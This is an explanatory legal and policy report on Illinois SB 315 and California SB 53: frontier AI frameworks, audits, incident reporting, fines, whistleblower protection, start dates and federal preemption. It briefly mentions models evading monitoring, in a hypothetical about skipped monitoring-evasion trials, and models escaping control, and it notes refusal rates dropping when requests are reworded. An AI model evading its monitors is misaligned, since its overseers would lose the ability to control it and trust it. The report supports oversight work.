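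The suit suggests that the state may learn little through SB 53 alone. Bonta alleges that OpenAI disclosed only about a third of the 80 or more incidents (27 according to Xinhua, 28 according to Focal News). If so, the Attorney General learned of the rest by investigating. Cal OES may have heard of some of those earlier in an internal-use summary, unless OpenAI decided that testing isn't "internal use".

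### What Cal OES has received

Cal OES has a secure online portal where developers can submit their internal-use summaries, and both developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. According to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, an incident report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use. Cal OES does not state on its web page how many summaries or reports it has received.

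Cal OES has probably received few summaries. If six companies had something to file every three months, it would have received 18 by the end of September 2026. A company that chose a yearly schedule might not have sent its first one yet. Nothing public shows whether the summaries are detailed or only a sentence long, so this half of the law has the least evidence behind it, though Illinois legislators may have found it the most useful to copy.

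Cal OES seems to be getting some expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's November report on implementing SB 53 with Singer, Bateman and others, has since joined the office. Another co-author has moved to Anthropic and an adviser has moved to OpenAI, so IEMA-OHS will be competing with rich companies for a small number of people. The report treats how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports as decisions California still has to make. Some of the vagueness in the first year's documents may therefore reflect a lack of guidance as well as companies' caution.

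Cal OES must produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents, in anonymised and combined form, starting from 1 January 2027. SB 53 doesn't require the report to discuss internal-use summaries. The first official account of AI safety incidents in California could also leave out the Hugging Face breach, the most serious incident known to the public, because Cal OES decided that it was not reportable.

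IEMA-OHS will have more freedom in its own yearly report. It could describe a breach that no company had to report and publish how many internal-use summaries it had received, which would at least show whether companies were filing them.

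## Who checks compliance, and what are the penalties?

From 2028, large developers in Illinois will have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can read much that the public can't, whereas the watchdog that complained about OpenAI in California could compare only public documents. The Attorney General can ask a court to fine a company that has broken the rules, but the fines are small for companies of this size.

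### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks compliance with all of Section 10, including the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, redactions and the truth of the company's statements about catastrophic risk. The audit doesn't cover the rules on incident reports, ownership filings and employee protection, which are in other sections, although Latham & Watkins and Cooley describe it as covering the whole Act. The auditor would have to mention an incident reported a week late only if the company had also broken a promise in its framework.

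The Act doesn't explain how to audit a safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests turning each promise into a "control", a specific thing the reviewer can look for. OpenAI, for example, promises to record why it accepts the risk that remains after safeguards. The matching control would be a written explanation dated before each release. The auditor could list the year's releases and ask for the explanation for each one.

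Compliance is hard to review when a company's promises are vague. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewers may have to report that they can't determine whether a company complied, or may merely confirm compliance with promises that almost any behaviour would satisfy. They suggest that reviewers list the promises that need clearer wording. An Illinois auditor could include such a list in the report's recommendations, and the company would have to publish the list unless it had grounds for redaction.

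### Who may be the auditor

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore bring in specialists rather than employ its own AI scientists.

The most practical arrangement may be for an accounting firm and an AI evaluation organisation to do the audit together. Homewood and colleagues find that the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to check compliance and handle confidential information but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research are expert at testing models but had never conducted a compliance review when the paper appeared.

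Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose a small firm gets 60% of its income from auditing one AI company and owns no shares in it. The arrangement is probably lawful, since the Act expressly allows the company to pay for the firm's services, but the firm would have a strong reason not to upset its client. Homewood and colleagues think reputation creates an opposing incentive, since companies want auditors whom others trust.

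The Act also doesn't clearly stop an auditor from selling the company other services. A firm could test a model for dangerous abilities and, months later, check its own work by auditing whether the company had arranged proper outside testing. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest in the report, but the conflict would remain.

Illinois adopted none of the stronger protections recommended in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls for standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

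### What the auditor may see

The company must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. To protect its secrets, it may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying or note-taking. These precautions are reasonable because third parties sometimes cause security incidents. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 such incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

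The word "materials" clearly covers documents and test records, but it is less clear whether an auditor may insist on interviewing employees or running a model. Brundage and colleagues propose staff interviews and access to the inside of models, with deeper access for audits that need to give more confidence. An Illinois auditor who was refused an interview could say so in the report, because the report must describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed.

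Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for such audits, ranging from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They say nobody can yet reach the top two levels, and they recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Illinois doesn't require a particular level, so two companies could both publish clean audits that deserve quite different amounts of trust.

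### The report and its readers

The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the company has "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and any recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough power
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest
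- the methods and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. It must also send the redacted copy to IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General. Officials therefore see no more than the public does, even if they ask for the report under the Act. However, the Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the two offices from public records requests, which suggests that it expected them to obtain some. The Attorney General might get one during a lawsuit. The company must keep the full text for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

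Illinois makes more of the audit public than even the most comprehensive option that Homewood and colleagues suggest, which would publish only a summary and share the details privately. But as in their most minimal option, a company with a bad audit result doesn't have to delay a release, withdraw a model or follow the auditor's recommendations.

The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company must "annually retain" an auditor, but the 30-day period starts only when the report arrives. A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want new releases and serious incidents to trigger further reviews.

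### Promises kept, but not necessarily good ones

Homewood and colleagues distinguish between a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, and an adequacy review, which assesses whether following it would keep risks low enough. Illinois requires only the compliance review.

Americans for Responsible Innovation made two criticisms of California's law, and the Illinois audit largely addresses the first but not the second. The first was that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions" of its Attorney General. The second was that a company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Such a company could still pass an Illinois audit, because its conduct would match what it wrote.

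The auditor has some room to judge quality, though not to fail a company for accepting too much risk. A framework that doesn't describe how the company approaches one of the ten topics violates Section 10, even if the company follows it faithfully. The auditor also has to give an opinion on whether the company's internal controls work. To check a claim that a model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, the auditor has to look at the test results behind it.

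### Does anyone know how to do these audits?

Trade groups made the lack of qualified auditors their main argument for a veto. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) asked Governor Pritzker on behalf of the trade association NetChoice to reject the bill or at least remove the audit requirement. Bos argued that no body certifies or licenses auditors of frontier model safety, and that the "generally accepted auditing standards" the bill refers to don't exist for this field. Companies would risk a fine for failing to arrange an audit that, in Bos's view, nobody was qualified to carry out. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) also argued that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards.

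The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) recommends that Illinois follow Virginia's approach and start with a study. In Virginia, a state department must examine whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license independent organisations to verify AI systems.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the objection weak. It argues that the 2028 start leaves time to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to develop the missing expertise and methods. It also points out that the audit is fairly modest. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test it had promised, even though experts disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe.

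Some companies had also volunteered for similar checks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Emirati company G42 committed to yearly external audits of its compliance, and Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". These commitments suggest that the companies expected to find auditors who could do the work. OpenAI had promised outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not of whether it followed its framework, so it has more to set up.

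The shortage of auditors is probably manageable, because only about six companies may need an auditor. Latham & Watkins expects the pool of auditors to be small at first, since financial auditors may lack AI expertise and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. A market of six clients might also be too small to interest the Big Four accounting firms.

The lack of standards is the stronger part of the objection. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a missed test was material, and the Act gives them no way to settle it. NYU Stern accepts that audit methods need work and suggests that IEMA-OHS issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Illinois has neither, and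 the Act's fines don't apply to a careless auditor. CCIA's questions are good, but IEMA-OHS could study them before the first audits while the audit duty stays in place.

### False and misleading statements

A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about how it implements or complies with its framework.

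A true statement can still mislead. If a company announced that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests, but its testers had found that the figure fell to 40% when they reworded the requests slightly, the announcement would probably violate the rule. The rule also covers exaggeration, so a company could break it by inventing a frightening test result to make its model look powerful. Saying nothing about a risk is different because it isn't a statement, although it may breach a duty to publish.

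The Act exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company that relied on careful tests that later proved flawed should qualify. An executive who sincerely believed the model was harmless but never asked the testers acted in good faith, but probably not reasonably.

A company's reply to its critics could also fall under this rule. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework in February 2026, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws". If a company said this in Illinois and a court later found that it had broken its framework, the Attorney General could treat the reply as another violation. The company would then argue that it had interpreted the framework reasonably.

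### Fines

Under Section 25, the Attorney General can seek a fine from a large developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a compliant document that the Act requires
- makes a false or misleading statement that Section 10 forbids
- fails to have the yearly audit done
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

The maximum penalty is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the amount depends on how severe the violation is. A company can be penalized even if nobody was harmed. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a company that skipped the same test for three models might have committed one violation or three.

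These are small sums for the companies concerned, which must all have revenue above $500 million:

| Yearly revenue | $1 million as a share | $3 million as a share | Time needed to take in $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.2 days |
| $20 billion | 0.005% | 0.015% | 1.3 hours |
| $400 billion | 0.00025% | 0.00075% | 4 minutes |

Suppose a company could earn an extra $10 million by skipping a test and releasing a model three weeks early. If it thinks there is a one in four chance of a $1 million fine, the expected cost is $250,000. Even a certain fine of $3 million would leave it $7 million ahead, so fines alone won't deter a company with this much to gain from an early release.

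Publicity and other lawsuits may deter a company more than the penalties do. Cooley warns companies that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation. That risk gives a company reason to follow its framework, but also to press the auditor for gentle wording.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these fines. IEMA-OHS can impose its own penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false ownership statement, but it can't penalize a developer for failing to follow its safety framework. The Act gives members of the public no right to sue over violations, but it preserves their rights under other laws. Someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence and might use the audit report as evidence.

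The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk binds every frontier developer, but Section 25 penalises only large ones. For example, a start-up with $80 million in revenue would break the law if it told customers that its frontier model couldn't help with biological weapons when its own tests showed that it could. But the Attorney General couldn't seek a fine under the Act, and the customers couldn't sue under it. The start-up also wouldn't have a yearly auditor who might notice the false statement.

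The Attorney General would have to use other laws, such as the state's ban on consumer fraud. California's Attorney General has similarly sued OpenAI under general business law, accusing the company of "deceptive safety claims", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

### A skipped test

A hypothetical company with $20 billion in revenue promises in its framework, "Before each release, we will run 500 trials to see whether the model can evade our monitoring." In 2028 it releases three models. The second is late, so a manager cancels the trials after 40 and approves the release on 10 April. That day, the company publishes a transparency report that includes the sentence "We completed every assessment our framework requires."

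In October, the company hires an auditor, who asks for the record of 500 trials for each release. The company has complete records for two models and a spreadsheet with 40 trials for the third. The manager explains that the early results looked fine.

The auditor's report, delivered on 15 January 2029, describes the missing trials as a material deviation, gives the manager's explanation, and recommends that the company's software block any release without a complete test record. The auditor could still conclude that the company "substantially complied" with Section 10, since it kept nearly all its other promises. The company would almost certainly open its summary with that conclusion, but the summary could be misleading if it left out the deviation.

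By 14 February, the company has to publish the summary and the redacted report. It may redact details of how the trials work if they would help someone evade the monitoring, but it has no good ground for hiding that it ran only 40 trials, because that number isn't a trade secret and reveals no weakness an attacker could use.

The Attorney General reads the report and sues the company over two violations. The first is its failure to comply with its framework, which could cost up to $1 million. The second is a false statement in its transparency report, which could cost up to $3 million as a later violation. The company might defend the statement by showing that the employee who wrote it honestly thought the trials were complete, but that defense probably fails if nobody checked whether they were. The good-faith exception doesn't apply to the failure to comply with the framework.

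If the court imposes both maximum fines, the company pays $4 million, or 0.02% of its yearly revenue. The public learns of the skipped trials 310 days after the release, and customers may have been using the model the whole time.

### Employees who speak up

A safety engineer who saw the manager cancel the trials could have exposed the breach much sooner by calling the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline in April 2028. The company may not retaliate against safety staff who have reasonable cause to believe it has violated the Act and report this to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company.

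The engineer could also have used the anonymous internal channel that every large developer must provide. The company would have to send monthly updates on its investigation and share the report at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

The duty to comply with the framework makes whistleblower protections more useful. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) quotes an open letter in which AI company employees complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were unregulated. Skipping a promised test usually broke no law when frameworks were voluntary, but it violates the Illinois Act, so an engineer can report it without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

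Employees may also be the auditor's best source, if they are willing to talk. Homewood and colleagues warn that fear of retaliation can lead staff to withhold information from reviewers. SB 315's list of people to whom safety staff may safely report doesn't include the auditor. But the General Assembly amended the state's Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith, and that clause doesn't limit who may receive the disclosure. Read literally, it protects an engineer or a salesperson who tells the auditor about the cancelled trials.

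Section 25 doesn't list retaliation, so the Attorney General couldn't seek a fine under the Act if the company fired the engineer for the call. The engineer would have to sue under the Whistleblower Act instead.

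## When do the duties begin, and could federal law or the courts stop them?

SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 2028. Congress has passed nothing that would override the Act, and the bills before it in December 2026 are more favorable to state laws than those it was considering in the summer.

### The dates in the text

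The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 under Section 99, its last section. The date would have been the same under the state's default rule, because a bill that passes before June normally takes effect on the following 1 January.

Section 10 delays two duties. The framework duty starts on 1 January 2028, and so does the audit duty, except that a company gets 90 days after it first becomes a large developer if that is later. The subsections on transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements contain no dates, and neither do the sections on incident reports and employee protection, so all of these should take effect when the Act does.

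| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 July 2026 | Governor Pritzker signs the Act |
| 1 January 2027 | The Act takes effect, with its duties on transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incidents, false statements, employee protection, ownership statements and fees |
| About 1 April 2027 | First internal-use summaries are due from developers on the three-month schedule that have made an assessment |
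| 1 January 2028 | Framework and audit duties begin |
| 31 March 2028 | Audit duty begins for a company that first became large on 1 January 2028 |
| End of 2028 | Latest plausible deadline for existing large developers to hire their first auditor |
| 1 January 2029 | IEMA-OHS's first yearly report is due, and developers should have reviewed their first frameworks |

Whether a company counts as large depends on its revenue in the preceding calendar year, so most companies that become large will do so on 1 January. The framework duty has no 90-day grace period. A company whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would need a published framework on 1 January 2029, perhaps before it has finished calculating its 2028 revenue.

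### Why lawyers disagree about 2027

Wilson Sonsini's reading matches the table, with most provisions starting in 2027. Cooley gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the whole Act, and the law firm Covington & Burling says transparency reporting starts in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* gives two start dates for ownership statements. The date is 2027 in its list of key points, but a later sentence lists these statements with transparency and incident reports as duties "beginning January 1, 2028".

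Cooley's date can't be right for the whole Act. Besides Section 99, the section on ownership statements has its own starting date of 1 January 2027. The firm may have meant only the framework and the audit, the main subjects of its article.

The case for delaying only the transparency reports is stronger, because the reporting duty depends on the framework. A large developer must summarise the assessments it made "pursuant to" its framework and the other steps it took to fulfil it. The framework must also explain when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Legislators could hardly have expected companies to summarise their work under a document they didn't yet have to write. The due date of the state's first yearly report is a further hint. California's is due one year after its law took effect, while Illinois's is due two years after the Act takes effect, one year after the framework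 duty begins.

But Senator Edly-Allen's second amendment added the 2028 date to the framework subsection and left the transparency subsection without a date, and courts usually treat such a difference as deliberate. Much of the transparency report also doesn't depend on a framework. Any developer can list a model's release date and languages without one, and smaller developers must publish this basic report even though they never need a framework.

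The Act defines a framework broadly enough to cover a company's documented protocols, whether or not the company wrote them for Illinois, which resolves most of the remaining difficulty. Large developers have needed such a document in California since January 2026, so they should have assessments to summarise. A large developer with no framework anywhere would publish only the basic report.

The 2027 reading is therefore the better interpretation for transparency reports. The case for it is even stronger for internal-use summaries, because that clause covers "any assessment" and doesn't mention the framework.

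Suppose a large developer releases a model on 15 March 2027 and, following the 2028 reading, publishes nothing for Illinois. It still has to publish almost the same report for California, so it saves little more than the work of producing a machine-readable file, and it risks a fine of up to $1 million. A careful lawyer would therefore tell it to publish the file. Illinois would lose more information if companies also waited until 2028 to send internal-use summaries, because IEMA-OHS could miss about four filings from each company.

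If a company skips a promised test in June 2027, Illinois probably can't fine it for skipping the test, but can fine it for announcing that it ran the test. This is because the ban on false statements about complying with a framework starts in 2027, while the duty to comply starts only in 2028. The Attorney General could still try to fine a company in 2027 for breaking its Californian framework, since the penalty section covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and has no date of its own. That should fail, because the duty to comply won't have started.

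### What IEMA-OHS has to prepare

By 1 January 2027, companies will need a way to report incidents, a confidential channel for internal-use summaries, a form for ownership statements and the amount of the fee they must pay. The Act doesn't set a separate deadline for IEMA-OHS to provide these, and the agency does not appear to have announced them as of early December 2026. It could base the incident reporting system and the confidential channel on the portal that Cal OES already runs.

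The form and fee are the most urgent, because large developers need both to operate legally in Illinois. If IEMA-OHS hasn't published a form by 1 January, no company can comply. The agency would have to give notice and hold a hearing before imposing a penalty, and it would have trouble justifying one for failure to file a form it had not issued. A cautious company could still send a letter with the information the Act lists, such as its owners and contact persons.

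Each company must pay its "pro rata share" of the cost of administering the Act, but the Illinois General Assembly didn't specify how to calculate the shares. If the cost were $1.2 million and six companies paid equally, each would owe $200,000. If the shares depended on revenue, Alphabet would owe far more than Anthropic. Either sum would be small for these companies, but the agency has to choose a method before it can charge them.

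The General Assembly could also settle the dispute over dates by adding a sentence to the transparency subsection. No such change has been reported.

### Complying through a federal standard

Under Section 17, a developer can comply with the Act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that IEMA-OHS has designated. To qualify, the federal document must:

- set incident-reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, though the reports needn't go to Illinois
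- be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act
- require large developers to undergo independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois

California and New York have similar provisions, but Wilson Sonsini notes that theirs cover only incident reporting. The audit condition, which is new in Illinois, prevents a company from avoiding an audit, the state's most expensive duty, by choosing a federal standard that doesn't require one.

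The legislators may have made this condition too strict by accident. To meet it, federal audits must cover both the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting. The Illinois audit covers only Section 10, not the incident rules in Section 15, so a federal law that copied the Illinois audit word for word might not qualify. IEMA-OHS could reasonably overlook this, since federal requirements need only be "substantially equivalent" under the Act, but a strict reader could object.

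A developer that wants to use a designated federal standard declares that intention to IEMA-OHS. The developer then counts as complying with the Act "to the extent that" it meets the standard. If the standard had no rule on machine-readable summaries, the developer could argue that it no longer had to publish them. The Attorney General could respond that the federal standard replaces only the duties it matches, a reading that fits the words "to the extent that" better.

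A developer that declares its intention to meet a federal standard and then falls short violates the Illinois Act, but the Attorney General might not be able to fine it. Suppose a federal law required companies to report incidents within 24 hours, and a company took 48. The company would violate the Act, but Section 25 penalises a failure to report "as required by Section 15", and Section 15 allows 72 hours.

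No federal law currently meets the conditions. The closest is a voluntary accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now includes xAI). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

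In December the White House added dates. Each company is to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026, have minimum standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold its first board review by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

IEMA-OHS couldn't designate this accord even if it counted as a federal guidance document, because it doesn't legally require an audit and none of the commitments the White House published concerns incident reports. The accord may still help Illinois. If the companies keep their promise, they will have hired auditors a year before the state's audit duty begins, which would weaken the trade groups' argument that nobody is qualified to do the audits.

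### The president's orders

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, is the order most hostile to state AI laws. It calls for a single national policy and opposes "onerous and excessive" state rules, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Dunne describes the threat of withholding federal money as the order's other main tool, and credits it with getting legislation rolled back or narrowed in states including Colorado, Utah and Texas. The order did not stop California, New York or Illinois from regulating AI.

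The president's order can't cancel SB 315 because it only instructs his own departments. Overriding a state law takes a statute passed by Congress or a rule that an agency makes under powers Congress gave it. The administration can sue, put pressure on the state's budget, or ask Congress to act, as it did in March 2026 when it published recommendations for a national law.

The order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is less of a threat. It directs several departments and security agencies to do more about AI risks, preferably through voluntary cooperation with companies. Wilson Sonsini thinks Illinois may be more exposed to a federal challenge than California or New York because of its yearly audit requirement, but says it is far from clear that one will come. KPMG was similarly unsure in August.

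Since then, the White House has given six companies a deadline for hiring an auditor, which makes the administration's objection to audits harder to sustain. Government lawyers would find it awkward to tell a judge that an outside audit is an excessive burden. The administration can still argue that audits should be voluntary, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

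### Bills before Congress

Pritzker said when he signed SB 315 that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", as Dougherty reported. If they did, the state law might not survive it. The proposals of 2026 treat state laws very differently:

| Proposal | Stage | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, 4 June | Would override state laws on AI model development for three years |
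| FRONTIER Act, first version | Introduced 23 July | Would override state laws on the catastrophic-risk issues it covers |
| Anthropic's draft | Published by Politico, 16 October | Would override some state laws, with the wording to be rewritten |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Before Congress in December | Would leave stronger state laws in force |
| MONITOR Act | Before Congress in December | Would leave stronger state laws in force |
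| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December | Would leave stronger state laws in force |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the clause in the June draft as focused on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that the clause could override all three states' frontier laws. If Congress had passed the draft with effect from July 2027, companies would have had federal duties, including audits, in place of the first two and a half years of the Illinois framework and audit duties.

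Representatives Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the clause in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said the new clause left alone state laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. The change satisfied Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft, but it did not exempt SB 315, which addresses catastrophic risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a summary that lists avoiding a patchwork of state laws among the bill's purposes.

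Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized that version in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. If the override had reached the whistleblower section of SB 315, a safety engineer in Illinois could have lost the right to report a skipped test to the state without gaining a similar federal right.

Supporters of state laws argued through the autumn for a federal minimum instead. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards and independent audits, with states free to go further. By 17 September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026).

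Anthropic, which had supported SB 315, was meanwhile circulating its own confidential bill. The bill would have let evaluators work without a licence and required the government to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before blocking a model. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the clause overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). If the bill passed, the new wording would determine whether SB 315 survived.

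By December the main proposals no longer had such a clause. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The shift is certainly large for the FRONTIER Act, which reversed its position on the question in less than five months. But Obernolte, the Republican who led the first version, has not formally joined the revised bill, and Trahan is still talking to him about it. An override could return in exchange for Republican votes.

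These bills could also affect SB 315 through Section 17. MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act would both rely on independent verification organisations, so either might satisfy the audit condition, depending on what those organisations had to check. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Their tests could reveal much more about how dangerous a model is than an Illinois audit would. But testing a model is different from auditing whether a company follows its own rules, so IEMA-OHS might be unable to designate the SAFE AI Act.

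None of the bills in Congress is likely to change what companies must do in January. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after SB 315 takes effect, and members would have to reintroduce any bill that hadn't passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in March 2027, those parts would take effect in September 2028, after the Illinois framework and audit duties had begun.

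Section 35 of SB 315 makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state, so Chicago and other Illinois cities can't add their own rules.

### Could a company refuse to write the documents?

Wilson Sonsini reported in July 2026 that the federal government had not challenged either SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A company or trade group could also sue, and its most promising argument would probably be free speech. The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and SB 315 requires extensive written disclosures from companies.

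Courts are fairly lenient when a state makes a business disclose plain facts about what it sells. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a state can usually require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising if the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome. A requirement to disclose a model's release date and supported languages would easily pass this test, but it is much less clear that a company's views on how its model might contribute to 50 deaths are uncontroversial.

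Challengers would cite two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court kept in place an order blocking a rule that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce the risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it found that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. SB 315 similarly requires companies to describe and assess disputed dangers. Keeping the internal-use summaries confidential might not protect that requirement from being struck down, since the businesses in *NetChoice* didn't have to publish their assessments either.

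The state has a good reply, because those rules concerned lawful speech that users post and read, and the judges worried that officials were using reports to influence it. SB 315 concerns weapons of mass destruction, crimes that AI models commit without human supervision, and models that escape control. It also lets each company choose its own thresholds, so no company has to endorse the state's opinion of AI. A challenger could answer that a chatbot's explanation of chemistry is speech too, but a state has a much stronger interest in preventing a chemical attack than in how a website defines hate speech.

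The duties to report incidents and test results seem fairly likely to survive a court challenge because the reports are mostly factual. The framework duty is more vulnerable, since it requires a company to explain its judgments. Federal judges in Illinois wouldn't have to follow the two California decisions, because Illinois is in a different appeals circuit.

xAI, one of the companies that SB 315 covers, has already made a similar argument against AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Its December 2025 lawsuit claimed, among other things, that the law compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. SB 315 would be harder to attack over trade secrets, because it lets companies redact them from what they publish. NetChoice, which asked Pritzker to veto the bill, could also sue, as it often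 does over state internet laws.

### Could Illinois be regulating other states' business?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from elsewhere, or burden trade between states far more than the local benefits justify. A challenger could point out that every company likely to be covered has its headquarters outside Illinois, so out-of-state businesses would pay to comply with a law that Illinois voters chose.

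This is a weak argument that the law discriminates against out-of-state companies, because an Illinois company of the same size would have the same duties. The Supreme Court rejected a comparable challenge in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The justices refused to strike down the law merely because it changed how people did business elsewhere.

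Kevin Frazier's distinction between pig pens and AI models could matter more when a court weighs burdens against benefits, but SB 315 doesn't require separate models. The Act's main burdens are documents, filings and a yearly audit, and California already requires much of the paperwork. Illinois can claim that the Act protects its residents from mass-casualty attacks, although a judge might ask how much a document that the company writes for itself reduces that danger.

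The challenge would be strongest if the Attorney General demanded internal-use summaries from a company with no users or offices in Illinois. A judge might avoid the constitutional question by reading the Act to cover only developers with some activity in the state.

Even a successful lawsuit might remove only part of the Act. Section 97 makes its provisions severable, so the rest can survive if a court strikes one down. If a judge decided that Illinois couldn't compel a company to write a framework, the company might still have to report incidents, send its internal-use summaries and hire an auditor, though the auditor would have much less to check.
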